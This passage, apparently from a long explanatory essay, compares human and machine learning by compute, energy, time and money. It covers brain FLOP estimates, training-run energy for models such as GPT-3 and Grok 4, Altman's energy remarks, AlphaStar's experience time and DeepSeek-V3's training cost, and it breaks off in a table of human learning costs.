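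The larger part is an argument that imitating a machine takes more computation than doing its task directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, or far more slowly by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes expects that programmers who understood the brain's learning method would run it directly, without simulating neurons. For example, one line of code for a sine wave could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. Byrnes reduces the estimate by a factor of about 100 for this, and acknowledges having no justification for the size of the factor. Game console emulators support the principle. The 1990 Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs running at 25 megahertz could play its games well enough, but an emulator that copied the console faithfully struggled on a 3-gigahertz machine.

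The argument for high estimates of the brain's compute starts with the complexity of single neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed 5 to 8 layers to imitate one cortical neuron in detail. Extending this to the whole brain could give about 10^21 FLOP/s. However, they didn't test how many neurons it would take to imitate the artificial network, and much of the detail may be irrelevant to what the neuron computes. Byrnes points out that describing a working transistor takes a physical model with 22 parameters, even though it acts only as a switch in a computer.

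Another way to reach a high figure is to treat each synapse as one parameter in a network that runs all the time. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas an ordinary artificial network uses every parameter at every step. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, argues that graphics chips are fast only at this second kind of arithmetic, so a chip would have to process about 10^15 connections, most of them zeros, a hundred times per second, or 10^17 FLOP/s. The researcher known as davidad gets the same figure by estimating the computation needed for learning. If each synapse has about ten changing quantities that matter for memory, and each needs updating a hundred times per second, learning takes 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second.

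Cannell's figure depends partly on present-day chips, and better hardware for sparse networks would lower it. Nobody can yet measure the biological quantities behind Davidad's figure well enough to test it.

### A lifetime of brain activity against a training run

Multiplying the brain's compute rate by 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) gives a lifetime total to compare with a training run, since the brain uses the same activity to learn and to work. The table gives $R_{\text{compute}}$, the machine's total divided by the person's.

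| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Who supports it | Total by age 32 (FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10^22 | 3,800 | 50,000 |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 10^23 | 380 | 5,000 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" enough | 10^24 | 38 | 500 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^26 | 0.38 | 5 |
| 10^21 | Detailed model of each neuron | 10^30 | 0.00004 | 0.0005 |

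Llama used thousands of times as much compute as the person if the brain's compute is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but less than half as much if it is at the top. Grok 4 used more than the person across the whole range, but only five times as much at the top, and the estimate of Grok 4's compute could be off by that much. Other choices matter far less. For instance, stopping the count at age 18 and including only waking hours would lower the human total by a factor of about three.

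These ratios also compare the compute used by the whole brain with that used to train a language model. Cannell prefers to compare GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, with only the parts of the cortex that handle language, whose lifetime total he puts at 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP. By that estimate, GPT-3 used 30 to 300 times as much compute. The narrower comparison is fairer for language, but it leaves out the seeing, handling and moving that helped the person learn what the words mean. Like the token ratios, none of these figures is tied to a stated performance score.

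Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the same multiplication to forecast how much compute it might take to train a transformative AI. Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by 30 years to get about 10^24 FLOP, then multiplied that by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. Byrnes objects that this counts the inefficiency twice, because converting neurons to FLOP already puts the estimate in terms of human-made hardware. Either way, the extra factor is a guess about a future machine, so it doesn't belong in the human total when that total is compared with an existing model's.

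### Buying data efficiency with compute

A developer who is short of data can often compensate by using more compute. The simplest way is to train on the same text repeatedly, which works almost as well as training on new text for up to about four passes. Since $D$ counts every token processed, four passes take four times the compute of one.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a method for learning more from a fixed collection of text. It finds pairs of documents on related themes, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to write new documents for the main training run. Yang and colleagues tested it on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens. It outperformed repeating the original text, and achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20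 times as much distinct text. The final runs used equal numbers of tokens, but finding the pairs, training the document-writing model and generating the new documents took additional compute.

A method can improve both the data ratio and the compute ratio at once, at least while easy improvements remain. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 160 million tokens of shifting grid patterns produced by simple random rules, then on ordinary text. The network learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch.

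The clearest trade of compute for data is in games. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns a model that predicts what a game will do next. It tries out promising actions in that model before each move, and later reviews old play with an improved model to learn more from it. It played each of 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps, or about two hours. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

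Still, it beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games. It got about 62,000 points in *Asterix* against 8,500 for people, but 100 in *Private Eye* against roughly 70,000. A few huge wins pull up the mean. The losses are mostly in games with rare rewards or large mazes to explore, where a person's prior knowledge of keys, doors and clues should help most. For the 15 games, $S_{\text{data}}$ at the human score is at most two hours. For the other 11, two hours wasn't enough, and we can't tell from this result how much would be.

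### Whether imagined practice counts as experience

Byrnes doesn't accept that such methods close the gap with people. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which trained on some 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. A developer with scarce data has good reason to care about the 100, but a comparison with a person should count the other games as well.

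People rehearse too, and the brain replays recent events during rest and sleep. Byrnes argues that someone who is replaying a memory isn't paying attention to the world, so the replay replaces new experience and can't add much to the total. One reader of the essay on the sample efficiency gap suggested that the brain might run unconscious simulations much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. If the reader were right, the count of human practice would be far too low, but no one has measured how many such simulations a brain runs.

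It is best to report two numbers for data, one for real experience and one that also includes everything imagined or replayed. One number is enough for compute, because an imagined move requires arithmetic just as a real one does, and multiplying a brain's rate of computation by the number of seconds in a life already counts daydreams and sleep.

### Mistakes that change the result

The most common mistake is to compare a rate with a total. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's main range, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is 38 times that total, but comparing it with the brain's rate makes the gap look like 38 billion. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, is faster than every brain estimate in Carlsmith's main range, but it would need about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP.

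Counting synapses as parameters in the rule also goes wrong. With 10^14 synapses for $N$ and the 300 million tokens of an 18-year-old's language for $D$, the rule gives 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This calculation wrongly assumes that the brain works only when a word arrives and that every synapse then takes part, even though the result looks reasonable. A synapse also stores less than a parameter does. An image network can learn to detect edges once and apply the result everywhere, whereas the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect them separately for each small patch of the view. Byrnes estimates that an adult brain stores roughly 10 to 100 gigabytes, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per synapse.

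Comparing inference compute instead of training compute can reverse the result. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, Llama's training took 38 times as much compute as the person's first 32 years. But Llama needs only 2 FLOP per parameter to produce a token, so a 1,000-word answer of about 1,500 tokens takes 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP. The brain uses that much compute in just over a second, so a person who takes an hour to write the same answer uses 3,000 times as much as the model.

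## Measuring energy, and keeping training apart from use

People often set the brain's 20 watts, a rate, beside the megawatt-hours of a training run, a total. Twenty years last about 175,000 hours, so by the age of 20 a brain has used

$$20 \text{ W} \times 175{,}000 \text{ h} = 3.5 \text{ million watt-hours} = 3.5 \text{ MWh}$$

A whole body uses about 100 watts, or 17.5 MWh over the same period. The total is slightly too high, because 100 watts is about 2,065 kilocalories a day and small children eat less.

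We can also compare power, the rate of energy use. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, the same power as 200 to 800 million human brains. This comparison is useful for planning power stations, not for judging how efficiently a model learns.

### The energy of named training runs

Few developers publish the energy a training run used. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open models, estimates it from chip time when developers disclose nothing else. In *Position* (2026) the formula is

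$$E = \frac{H \times P \times \text{PUE}}{1000}$$

Here $E$ is the energy in kilowatt-hours, $H$ the total hours of chip time and $P$ the average power of a chip in watts. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the electricity that enters the data centre divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. If nobody has measured $P$, the chip's rated maximum gives an upper bound.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and 310,000 MWh of electricity. That averages about 1,260 watts per chip, but an H100 is rated for at most 700 watts. The rest presumably went to the other parts of the servers, the network and the cooling.

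| Training run | Energy (MWh) | Ratio to a brain over 20 years | Ratio to a body over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucano 2 | 20.7 | 6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 370 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | 32,800 | 9,400 | 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 310,000 | 89,000 | 18,000 |

The GPT-3 figure comes from a 2021 paper by Patterson and colleagues, which *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate from *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025).

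*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes Tucano 2, a series of small Portuguese language models whose developers tracked the project's electricity use. The project used slightly more energy than a human body does in 20 years. Pretraining, continued pretraining and later training took only 3.7 MWh of the total, and other phases took the rest. Continued pretraining starts from an already trained model, and the total excludes the energy used to train that model.

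Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, calculates a similar break-even point, with 25 years of human life taking about as much energy as training a 10-billion-parameter model. The "orders of magnitude" advantage for brains that Toyoizumi and colleagues describe therefore holds for GPT-3 and larger models but not for small ones. None of these ratios is $R_{\text{energy}}(C)$, because nobody has matched the skill of the person and the model.

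### Learning and use in four cells

Separating learning from use, for both the person and the machine, gives four quantities.

| | Learning | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.5 MWh for the brain, or 17.5 MWh for the body, over 20 years | 20 watt-hours (Wh) for the brain, or 100 Wh for the body, per hour of work |
| Machine | 1,287 MWh for GPT-3, about 310,000 MWh for Grok 4 | about 0.3 Wh for a typical chatbot answer |

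Comparing the two cells in the learning column gives $R_{\text{energy}}(C)$ if both learners reach the same level. Comparing the two cells in the use column shows which learner uses less energy if both do the same task to the same standard. Within a row, adding a share of the learning energy to the energy of use gives the full energy of one learner's task.

Comparing the energy of training on one side with the energy of use on the other is misleading in either direction. A model's training looks enormous beside one human answer, just as a person's upbringing does beside one chatbot answer. The 17.5 MWh a person's body uses during that upbringing would power about 58 million chatbot answers.

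The figure for a person's learning also covers everything else they do in their first 20 years. For machines, some published figures combine training and use. The French company Mistral reported a combined 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training its Mistral Large 2 model and 18 months of use, according to *Expert Assessment*. The programmer Simon Willison considers Mistral's report the best data available, but complains that it doesn't separate training from use. Willison (2026) also criticises the major AI companies for refusing to publish full energy figures.

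### Altman's argument, step by step

Altman made his remarks on 20 February 2026, in an interview with The Indian Express during an AI summit in India. The interviewer, Anant Goenka, had brought up claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. The claim is far off for an average query, which Altman had put at 0.34 Wh in June 2025, about 2% of a 15 Wh phone battery. It is closer to the truth for the most demanding queries, since *Expert Assessment* cites measurements of more than 33 Wh for a long prompt to a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o3.

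Altman called it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses on one "inference query" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman*, 2026). He is right, because this compares training with use, which is one of the diagonals in the table.

He then said that training a person also takes energy, since it takes 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time. This comparison is fair because it counts the energy used for learning on both sides, but AI does badly in it. The food comes to about 17.5 MWh, and GPT-3's training took 74 times as much.

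He then added the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived to the human total. Tom's Hardware objected that evolution would belong in the machine's total too, and the same objection applies to data.

Altman's final comparison is between one answer from AI and one from a person, and he thinks AI has "probably" caught up. His own figure of 0.34 Wh per answer is 1,224 joules, which a brain uses in 61 seconds and a whole body in 12. On this figure, the model uses less energy than the person's brain whenever the brain would need more than about a minute for an equally good answer.

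The journalist Matteo Wong disagrees with Altman in an Atlantic article that also appears as Kritik Bakis' *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026). Wong argues that the brain uses significantly less energy on simple queries than even efficient leading models. Altman could still be right about longer ones. When someone takes two seconds to name the capital of France, their brain uses 40 joules, a thirtieth of ChatGPT's average, although the model would also use less than its average on such a short answer. When someone takes five minutes to write a 200-word reply, their brain uses 6,000 joules, five times ChatGPT's average.

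Altman didn't say how long the average query was or which models answered it, but other estimates are close to his. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives about 0.3 Wh. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters, and lists Google's measurement of 0.24 Wh for a typical request to its Gemini apps. Higher figures, such as a well-known 2.9 Wh from 2023, are based on less efficient ways of running the models.

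These numbers are for short answers, with a median of 300 tokens. For long ones, with a median of 5,000, Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.91 Wh, which would raise the break-even point for a brain from about one minute to nearly twelve. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that Altman's figure predates GPT-5. So "probably" is reasonable for a task that takes a person several minutes and a model a few hundred tokens, but the claim doesn't hold for every query.

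Even where AI uses less energy than a person for the same task, switching to it may not reduce total consumption. Toyoizumi and colleagues point out that the brain's energy use is nearly constant whatever it is doing, so answering one more question adds very little. If a person asks ChatGPT instead, their brain still uses 20 watts, and the data centre uses electricity as well. Wong also counts the energy used by the laptops and phones on which people type their prompts.

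Wong's larger objections are that the real problem with AI's energy use is its effect on the climate, and that comparing a child's upbringing to product development puts people and machines on equal terms. Altman conceded part of the first point, saying it was fair to worry about energy "not per query, but in total", according to a TechCrunch article that Ammon News reposted as *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot*.

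### Spreading the training energy over the answers

Altman's final comparison leaves training out altogether. Amortisation puts it back by spreading it over everything the model does:

$$E_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{train}}}{n} + E_{\text{use}}$$

$E_{\text{train}}$ is the training energy, $n$ is the number of tasks over the model's working life, and $E_{\text{use}}$ is the energy of running the model once. The table applies this to Grok 4, using the two medians from Oviedo and colleagues for $E_{\text{use}}$.

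| Answers over the model's life | Training share (Wh) | Total per short answer (Wh) | Total per long answer (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 310,000 | 310,000 | 310,000 |
| 1 billion | 310 | 310 | 314 |
| 10 billion | 31 | 31 | 35 |
| 100 billion | 3.1 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| 1 trillion | 0.31 | 0.62 | 4.2 |

For the person, suppose the task is a 200-word reply that takes five minutes. Someone who writes such replies for 1,800 hours a year over a 40-year career produces 864,000 of them. For the brain alone, the learning share is 4.1 Wh per reply and the writing takes 1.7 Wh, for a total of 5.7 Wh. For the whole body, the total is 29 Wh. People also need food outside working hours, and including every hour of those 40 years roughly doubles the totals, to 12 and 61 Wh.

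If answers are short and only working hours count, Grok 4 would match the person's energy per answer after 11 billion answers when the person's whole body is counted, or 57 billion when only the brain is. A service handling a billion queries a day would reach those totals in 11 and 57 days. At a million a day, reaching 11 billion would take 30 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Amortising training energy therefore makes a model look more efficient than a person if it is heavily used and less efficient if it is not, even though how efficiently each of them learned stays the same.

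The training share would be larger if it included experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. AI companies use many times as much compute on these as on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. If the extra energy were five times that of the final run, every entry in the table's training column would be six times as large. An estimate of the total energy used per answer should include this extra energy.

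For widely used models, the energy used to answer queries soon exceeds the energy used in training. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day would take 0.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh) daily, or 1.7 GWh if a tenth of them were long. At those rates, use would match Grok 4's training energy after about 15 months or six months, respectively. The daily total is more than a billion times the median of 0.31 Wh per query because it includes spare servers and because long answers pull the average above the median. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly observes that training is the most energy-intensive single event in a model's life but not necessarily the largest use of energy over that life.

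Industry-wide estimates of the share that goes to using models vary with the date. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) cites historical estimates that use accounts for 35 to 60% of machine learning's energy, and a Schneider Electric projection that use will account for 85% of AI's computing load by 2028. The paper also cites a calculation that a language model with as many requests as a search engine would consume 1,386 times the energy of training GPT-3.

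### Six joules a word

The length of an answer varies so much that energy per word is often easier to compare. Olin-Ammentorp starts with conversation, in which people speak about 200 words a minute:

$$\frac{20 \text{ W} \times 60 \text{ s}}{200 \text{ words}} = 6 \text{ joules per word}$$

A person speaking 100 words a minute uses 12 joules per word, and one speaking 300 uses 4. To estimate the figure for language models, Olin-Ammentorp doubled the energy per token measured for 12 of them in ML.Energy, a public benchmark, assuming two tokens per word. The models used distinctly less energy per word than people.

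This counts all of the brain's energy as energy for speech, although the brain is also keeping the speaker upright and processing what they see. Olin-Ammentorp includes those processes because a person can't switch them off. If only a tenth of the brain's energy counted, the figure would be 0.6 joules. The assumed number of tokens per word matters less. Using the 1.5 tokens per word of BabyLM's English text would lower the machine's energy per word by a quarter.

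Speaking speed also leaves out preparation. Someone who prepares for an hour and then gives a ten-minute talk of 2,000 words uses 42 joules of brain energy per word. Similarly, a reasoning model may use energy generating thousands of tokens before its visible answer.

The machine's advantage also shrinks when the model is larger or the measurement covers more of the equipment. Oviedo and colleagues list ML.Energy measurements that, at two tokens per word, come to about 0.8 joules a word for Llama 3.1 70B and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 405B. Their own estimate for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which includes the servers and cooling, is roughly 7.4 joules a word, slightly more than the speaker's brain uses.

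All of these machine figures depend on batching, which means running many users' requests through the chips at the same time. The chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token, and a batch shares that work. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token at batch size $b$ as

$$E_{\text{token}}(b) \approx \frac{mb + k}{b} = m + \frac{k}{b}$$

where $k$ is the energy of fetching the parameters and $m$ the extra energy for each request. With one user, the token takes $m + k$, and with a hundred it takes only $m + k/100$. Very large batches save little more and make everyone wait longer.

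Batching also makes a server's power a poor guide to the energy used per answer. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 7,100 watts in heavy use, more than 350 times as much as a brain. Suppose it generates 2,300 tokens a second across all its users. A 300-token answer then uses 0.13 seconds of the server's time and about 930 joules, or 0.31 Wh after adding 20% for the building.

Oviedo and colleagues find that estimates that ignore batching and other standard optimisations are 4 to 20 times too high for large commercial services. But the high figures may be realistic for a model that serves one user at a time. An increase of that size would raise Llama 405B from 4 joules a word to between 16 and 80. A brain uses 6 joules a word without batching, so the machine can use less energy than a person in a data centre but more in a setting such as a robot that works alone.

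### Why token counts are a poor substitute for a meter

Many developers publish token counts but not energy use. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested how well token counts work as a measure of energy. They measured the chips' energy use while 86 models with downloadable parameters took seven tests covering following instructions, knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools.

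Ranking the models by the number of tokens they generated put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order of energy use. In the most striking example, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated almost the same number of tokens on the same type of chip, but one used 23 times as much energy. The number of parameters in use predicted energy use even less well.

Energy per token isn't constant for a single model either. The last tokens of long outputs took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as earlier ones, partly because shorter requests had finished, so the energy was divided among fewer requests. Letting a model reason before answering raised its energy use about 3.7-fold on average, and how much its score improved depended heavily on the model family. On one chip, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning used 27 times as much energy as a Gemma model without it, and scored slightly lower.

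These measurements also allow a comparison with people at a stated level of performance. On one of the tests, an American mathematics competition for school students called AIME, the chips running models that scored above 80% used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer. Contestants get three hours for 15 problems, during which a brain uses 60 Wh. A student who solves 80% of them, or 12, therefore uses 5 Wh per correct answer, or 25 Wh counting the whole body. The most efficient models use about a third as much energy as the student's brain, and the least efficient use ten times as much. This comparison excludes the energy used to reach that level of mathematical ability.

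### Where the measurement stops

Yang and Armour measured only the chips. Google's total energy for serving its models, including idle machines, the rest of the servers and the building, is about 1.7 times the energy of the active chips. A human body uses five times as much energy as its brain. Comparing chips with a body therefore gives a ratio 8.5 times more favourable to the machine than comparing a data centre with a brain, even if all the measurements are correct.

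Which pair to use depends on the question. Comparing chips with brains suits a question about how efficiently the two kinds of hardware process information. Comparing data centres with bodies suits a question about what it takes to keep a chip or a brain running, since a chip needs cooling and a brain needs a heart and lungs. *TokWatt* (2026), a public database of the energy AI uses for tasks from chat answers to agents, labels its figures with their measurement boundaries, which helps readers avoid mixing boundaries.

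A still wider count would include the energy used to make the hardware and the fuel. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* attributes 20% of the carbon footprint of GPT-4's training to manufacturing. For people, the equivalent is the energy used to grow, transport and cook food. If each joule of food took nine more joules to produce (an invented figure), a 20-year-old's food would take 175 MWh, and Grok 4's ratio to the body would fall from 18,000 to about 1,800. A consistent count would also include the fuel used to generate the machine's electricity, since a gas-fired power station typically loses around half of its fuel's energy as heat.

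The broadest measure of human energy use would include everything a person's way of life consumes. Epoch AI compares the energy of Grok 4's final training run with a year's supply for a town of 4,000 Americans. That is 77.5 MWh per person, far more than a household's electricity, so it presumably includes transport, heating and industry. Twenty years at that rate come to 1,550 MWh, more than GPT-3's training took. By this count, Grok 4's training used as much energy as raising about 200 Americans to age 20. Most of that energy contributes little to learning, though, and people in countries that use far less energy also grow up to be skilled adults.

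The boundary matters just as much for a single skill. During 20 hours of driving lessons, a teenager's brain uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours and the body uses 2. At 30 miles per hour and 30 miles per gallon, the car burns 20 gallons of petrol, or about 670 kilowatt-hours.

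## Measuring time and money

A teenager's 20 hours of driving lessons usually take months to fit in. The 20 hours are experience time, which the learner spends on the activity itself. The months are wall-clock time, which runs from start to finish and includes sleep, school and waiting for the next lesson. Unlike a person, a machine can build up more experience time than wall-clock time, because many copies of it can practise at once. Machine learning therefore requires a third measure, machine-hours, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs. A thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 machine-hours, and so does one chip running for nearly three years.

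### AlphaStar's 44 days and 13,300 years

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for StarCraft II, shows how far the three measures can diverge. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes training 12 agents side by side in a league, where they played against each other and against saved copies of earlier agents. Each agent used 32 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, for 44 days, which comes to about 405,000 TPU-hours across all 384 TPUs. The games ran on ordinary processors, about 150 per agent, which adds 1.9 million processor-hours. A total in machine-hours is hard to interpret without the type of machine.

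The paper doesn't state how many years of play this amounted to. The figure of 13,300 years is a reconstruction in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. Each agent's training program processed about 50,000 game steps a second and used every step twice, so it received about 25,000 new steps a second. A step covered 0.369 seconds of play on average:

$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.369 \text{ s} \times (44 \times 86{,}400) \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11} \text{ s} \approx 13{,}300 \text{ years}$$

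Fortune (2019) gives only 200 years for the same 44 days, but that number probably comes from an earlier version. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that each agent trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs and experienced up to 200 years of play. Twice as many TPUs for about three times as long would give about 1,260 years per agent, which is close to the reconstruction's 1,110.

For comparison, suppose a professional player has practised ten hours a day for five years.

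| Measure | AlphaStar | Professional (assumed) | Machine divided by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience time | 13,300 years | 2.1 years | 6,400 |
| Wall-clock time | 44 days | 5 years | 0.024 |
| Machine-hours or person-hours | 405,000 TPU-hours | 18,250 hours | 22 |

AlphaStar learned about 40 times faster than a human in wall-clock time but needed 6,400 times as much play. Counting only one agent's games would lower the play ratio to about 530, though that agent learned from opponents that were also training. The ratio of 22 means little without a price for each kind of hour.

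The amount of play needed also depends heavily on the level of skill. Before the league began, AlphaStar learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18.5 years of play, which put it in the top 16% of human players. After 27 days in the league, or about 8,200 more years of play, it was in the top 0.5%, and after 44 days it was in the top 0.15%. Going from the top 16% to the top 0.5% took over 400 times as much experience as reaching the top 16%. It may have taken somewhat less, because DeepMind stopped the 27-day test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising. The 44 days don't include the time spent learning from the recorded games.

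### Many players, one set of parameters

Each AlphaStar agent played 16,000 matches at once. All copies of the agent used the same parameters and sent records of their play to a central group of chips, which used hundreds of these records for each parameter update. The copies fetched the new parameters every ten seconds. According to the reconstruction's figures, each match ran at little more than half of normal speed, so AlphaStar's speed came entirely from playing many matches at once.

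Sixteen thousand students can also practise for an hour each, but nobody can merge their brains afterwards. They can tell each other what they learned, but that is much slower and leaves out most of it. A person who needs all 16,000 hours of experience therefore has to get them one after another.

Machine training can't run entirely in parallel, because each adjustment starts from the parameters that the last one produced. At one update every ten seconds, AlphaStar's players went through about 380,000 successive sets of parameters in 44 days. Adding chips lets each adjustment draw on more games, but beyond some point it does little to reduce the number of adjustments needed.

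Copying a trained model reduces the learning time for the next machine to almost nothing. AlphaStar uses 55 million parameters when it plays, which take up 220 megabytes at four bytes each. A 100-megabit internet connection can transfer them in about 18 seconds, and the program runs on a single consumer graphics chip. A second human professional would need another five years. Dividing AlphaStar's experience among 6,400 copies gives each one 2.1 years, the same as the professional, even though the method of learning hasn't improved. Counting the copies makes sense for someone who needs thousands of skilled players, but not for comparing how brains and networks learn.

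Even for the first purpose, copying has limits. Every copy needs a chip to run on. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. Copies also share the same gaps in training. A few weeks before AlphaStar's tests, the game's publisher changed the set of maps. DeepMind didn't retrain AlphaStar, so it played only on the four maps that remained from the old set.

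### How long recent training runs take

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete timetable for training a language model with 32 billion parameters. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. The first pass through 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 28,000 years to read that much text. Further training on selected text and long documents took 2.5 days, and the later stages, which the team ran several times with different settings, took nine days.

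If speed grew in proportion to the number of chips, staying on 512 chips would have added 35 days to the schedule without changing the chip-hours. The 56 days include crashes, restarts and the time spent choosing between versions, but not the research that produced the method.

DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from 2024 that came close to the best of its time, took about as long. Its pretraining used 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which is 54 days. Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours would take 51 days on 200,000 chips or 103 days on 100,000.

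Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The limit exists because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate $g$, and the developer can't change them once a run has started. For a run of length $T$ that has to finish by a fixed date, the useful training is proportional to

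$$T e^{-gT}$$

which is largest when $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money. Then $g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 \approx 1.4$ per year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Nothing similar limits a person's education, since waiting a year doesn't provide a better brain.

### From chip-hours to dollars

The best-known price of a training run is DeepSeek-V3's. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million hours for pretraining, 119,000 for learning to handle longer documents, and 5,000 for later training, all on Nvidia's H800 chips. At two dollars an hour:

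$$2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

The two dollars an hour is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that the model took a similar number of hours, about 2.5 million, but cost only $2.9 million, because it assumes a price of about $1.16 an hour.

When a developer doesn't publish the hours, we can estimate the cost from the training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use

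$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{s \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

where $F$ is the training compute, $s$ the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, $u$ the share of that speed it achieves, and $p$ the price of an hour, which they put at 1.50 to 3.00 dollars. With a $u$ of 15 to 35%, DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, the formula gives anything from 2.6 to 12 million dollars. A dollar estimate based on FLOP can therefore be off by a factor of two in either direction even when the FLOP count is right.

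The cost also depends on whether it includes idle chips. Ettinger and colleagues price Olmo 3 at $2.75 million, at two dollars per chip-hour for all 1,024 chips over the full 56 days. Charging for only 512 chips during the first 9.5 days would lower the cost to about $2.5 million.

### What the final run leaves out

DeepSeek's report states that its $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The calculation also has no separate entry for salaries or data, and it seems to leave out the cost of training the DeepSeek-R1 model used to train some of V3's reasoning. Such figures normally also leave out failed runs, but the team reports that it never had to return to an earlier point in this run.

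The purchase price of the chips is also missing, though a rental price covers a share of it. At an assumed 30,000 dollars each, 2,048 chips would cost 61 million dollars. If they last four years, 57 days of use account for about 2.4 million of that. A company repeating the run would need the full 61 million at the start only if it bought the chips instead of renting them.

Counting only final training runs can leave out most of the spending on research. Denain and Wu report that these runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. These figures exclude staff costs. For models of GPT-4's generation, Epoch AI attributes 47 to 67% of development costs to hardware, 29 to 49% to research staff and only 2 to 6% to energy.

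Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final run alone, for the model released in 2025, cost 490 million dollars. It reached this figure first by multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price of about two dollars. It also reached it by adding the value that purchased chips lost during the run to the cost of electricity, which is between 25 and 62 million dollars at the assumed prices.

No published estimate covers the full cost of Grok 4. If its developer, xAI, divided its compute spending between research and training in the same proportions as the companies that Denain and Wu studied, the two together would have cost 2.2 to 5.1 billion dollars. Adding staff costs, at their share of spending for models of GPT-4's generation, gives roughly 3 to 10 billion dollars, still without payments for data. The range is wide because the proportions come from other companies and some of the research will also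 benefit later models, but the full cost was probably at least six times the cost of the final run.

### Four prices for a person

Human learning also has several possible prices, and which one to use depends on the question. The dollar figures in this table are round assumptions for the United States.

| What the price covers | Assumed cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a child to 18 | $300,000 | What does it cost to bring up a capable adult? |
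| Thirteen years of public school | $195,000 | What does society pay for general teaching? |
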